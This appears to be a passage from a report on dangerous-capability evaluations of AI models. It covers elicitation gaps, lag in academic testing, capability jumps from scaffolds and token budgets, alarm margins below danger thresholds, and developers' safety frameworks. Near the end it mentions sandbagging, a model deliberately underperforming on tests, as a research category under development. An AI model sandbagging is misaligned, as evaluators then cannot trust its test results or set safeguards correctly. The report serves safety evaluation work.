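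Policymakers also read academic research, which is often further behind. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models on practical tasks in medicine, law, programming and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

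The size of this lag is uncertain because most papers don't report when their tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a test date 180 days before publication, and other assumptions gave medians from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers that reported a test date and could be scored, the median was 3.52 points.

These figures measure the use of old or cheap models, which is a different problem from weak elicitation. On elicitation, the audit mostly shows how little researchers report. Among papers with readable full text on reasoning models, 21% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had tools. An unreported setting isn't necessarily a weak one, but without that information a reader can't tell whether a failure came from the model or the setup.

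Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how weaknesses could add up by lowering a software benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine successive downgrades. The final figure is a rough guess, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also involve a change of model. Still, small handicaps can combine into a large loss, since nine independent ones that each preserve 90% of a score together preserve only 39%.

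The audit covers academic papers rather than the tests developers run before release, so it supports the third premise only indirectly. AISI's hacking results are better evidence, though they cover only one kind of danger.

### Crossing the level with no training run

A large round of reinforcement learning gives a developer an obvious occasion to run new tests, but a new prompt, tool or scaffold may not, and a customer's decision to spend more on tokens does not. In its 2023 review of methods for improving trained models, Epoch AI warned that a system for regulating large training runs would miss these cheap improvements. It recommended extending the rules to cover enhancement and deployment.

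A model can cross the danger threshold without anyone inventing a new technique. AISI notes that as the price of tokens falls, more people can afford the budgets at which an ability appears. The number of people able to misuse a model and its scaffold could therefore grow while both stay the same.

The developer may still notice a jump if customers can reach the model only through its servers, because it can examine what they send and receive. It can then limit how often they use the model or withdraw a feature. Epoch AI suggests that such monitoring could reduce the need for caution at release. Monitoring offers no protection once the weights are public or stolen, because nobody can then watch how people use the model or take it back.

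New releases also help a little, because developers test each one with more recent methods and may learn that the previous model was more capable than they thought. But this helps only if they go back to the older model, which may still be in use under weaker safeguards.

### A margin below the threshold

The usual proposal is to act before a model's score reaches the dangerous level. METR (2024) built this into an example protocol that runs a model on tasks ranging from easy to worrying, gives guidance on elicitation gaps, and recommends protections based on the result. Epoch AI similarly recommends testing with the best enhancements available, treating the score as a lower bound, and adding a safety buffer.

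If T is the dangerous level, S the measured score and M the margin, the developer strengthens its safeguards when

S ≥ T − M.

The margin has to cover both the elicitation gap in the current test and any gains made before the next test. A developer can build this margin into the pass mark. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

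A developer could set M by comparing several older models' pre-release scores with the best scores anyone has since obtained from the same weights. It would then choose a margin near the top of the range of gains, because the average gain would be too small about half the time.

An alarm threshold should allow for later gains in the odds of success rather than in percentage points, because on an S-shaped curve the same improvement adds more points in the middle than near the bottom. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That gain multiplies the odds of success by about eight. The same multiplication would take a model from 11% to 50%, so if 50% is the danger level, the alarm should be at about 11%, which is close to Anthropic's old pass mark for a single task. Subtracting the 25-point gain from 50% would put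 the alarm at 25%, but the same improvement would take a model at that level to 73%.

Testing against a low alarm level takes many attempts. A model that succeeds 11% of the time will fail 20 times in a row in about one test out of ten, and the tester will record a score of zero. The margin is then no use, because the tester can't tell from a zero whether the model is just below the alarm level or nowhere near it.

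### When the margin is the wrong size

A margin wide enough for the largest gains would restrict many harmless models. On AISI's hacking tasks, the larger budget made the time horizon seven times as long. If the danger level were a 14-hour horizon, a tester using the small budget would have to flag models at two hours. AISI had estimated that horizons measured with the small budget were doubling every 4.7 months, so the tester would flag models about 13 months early. In this case it makes more sense to test with the larger budget and keep the margin for gains that nobody can test yet.

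Gains also differ too much between tasks for one margin to suit them all. A margin based on HealthBench would be far too small for hacking, and one based on hacking would be needlessly strict for medical conversations. Dangerous projects may combine both kinds of work, and a general benchmark doesn't show which kind limits the model.

Measurements on old models also don't carry over reliably to new ones. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens. Across models released over the previous year, time horizons grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A margin measured on last year's models would therefore probably be too small for next year's.

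Records of past gains don't cover new kinds of technique. PaLM's middle-sized model went from 7% to 74% on word problems when it wrote out its steps, which multiplied its odds of success by about 36. If the danger level were 50%, a tester would have had to set the alarm below 3% to allow for that gain in advance. A tester who had seen only direct answers would have had no reason to choose so low a figure. Access to laboratory equipment or missing information can produce a gain that earlier scores gave no sign of. Epoch AI lists the total improvement available from combined enhancements as an open question.

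Testers can make some gains less surprising by measuring how success changes with budget instead of reporting a single score. If success is still rising at the largest budget, the result understates what the model can do by an unknown amount. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. It is also working on ways to predict the results of large runs from small ones, and on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough that the difficulty of the hardest task a model can solve has levelled off. AISI has suggested that elicitation experiments could also show where future models are heading. These methods help testers anticipate gains from more of a known input, such as tokens, but are much less useful for gains from an input nobody has thought of.

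### Company rules and repeated tests

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company treats the result of any one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. It plans to combine tests that it can run often with rarer, more rigorous ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists several research categories for which the company is still developing its account of the danger and its elicitation techniques. They include long-range autonomy and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

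OpenAI has committed to keep reassessing its safeguards. This addresses later capability gains only if the company also retests the model with newer methods, since safeguards that suited a model at release may not suit the same model with a better scaffold. OpenAI (2026) has since published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach.

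Anthropic has moved away from the policy design that the threshold argument most directly concerns. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy matched capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and includes rules on the timing, contents and external review of published Risk Reports.

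Reports of this kind could reveal gains from elicitation before a new model comes out, if each includes new tests of models already in use. The tests need to be new because repeating last year's test in last year's scaffold would mostly reproduce the old score.

Outside testers are also starting to share methods. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international AI evaluation network, treats elicitation experiments as part of designing and running a test. But a third party can apply them to a released model only if it has access and a reason to retest. A widely used new scaffold, a new tool or a steep fall in token prices would each be a good reason, even though none involves a training run.
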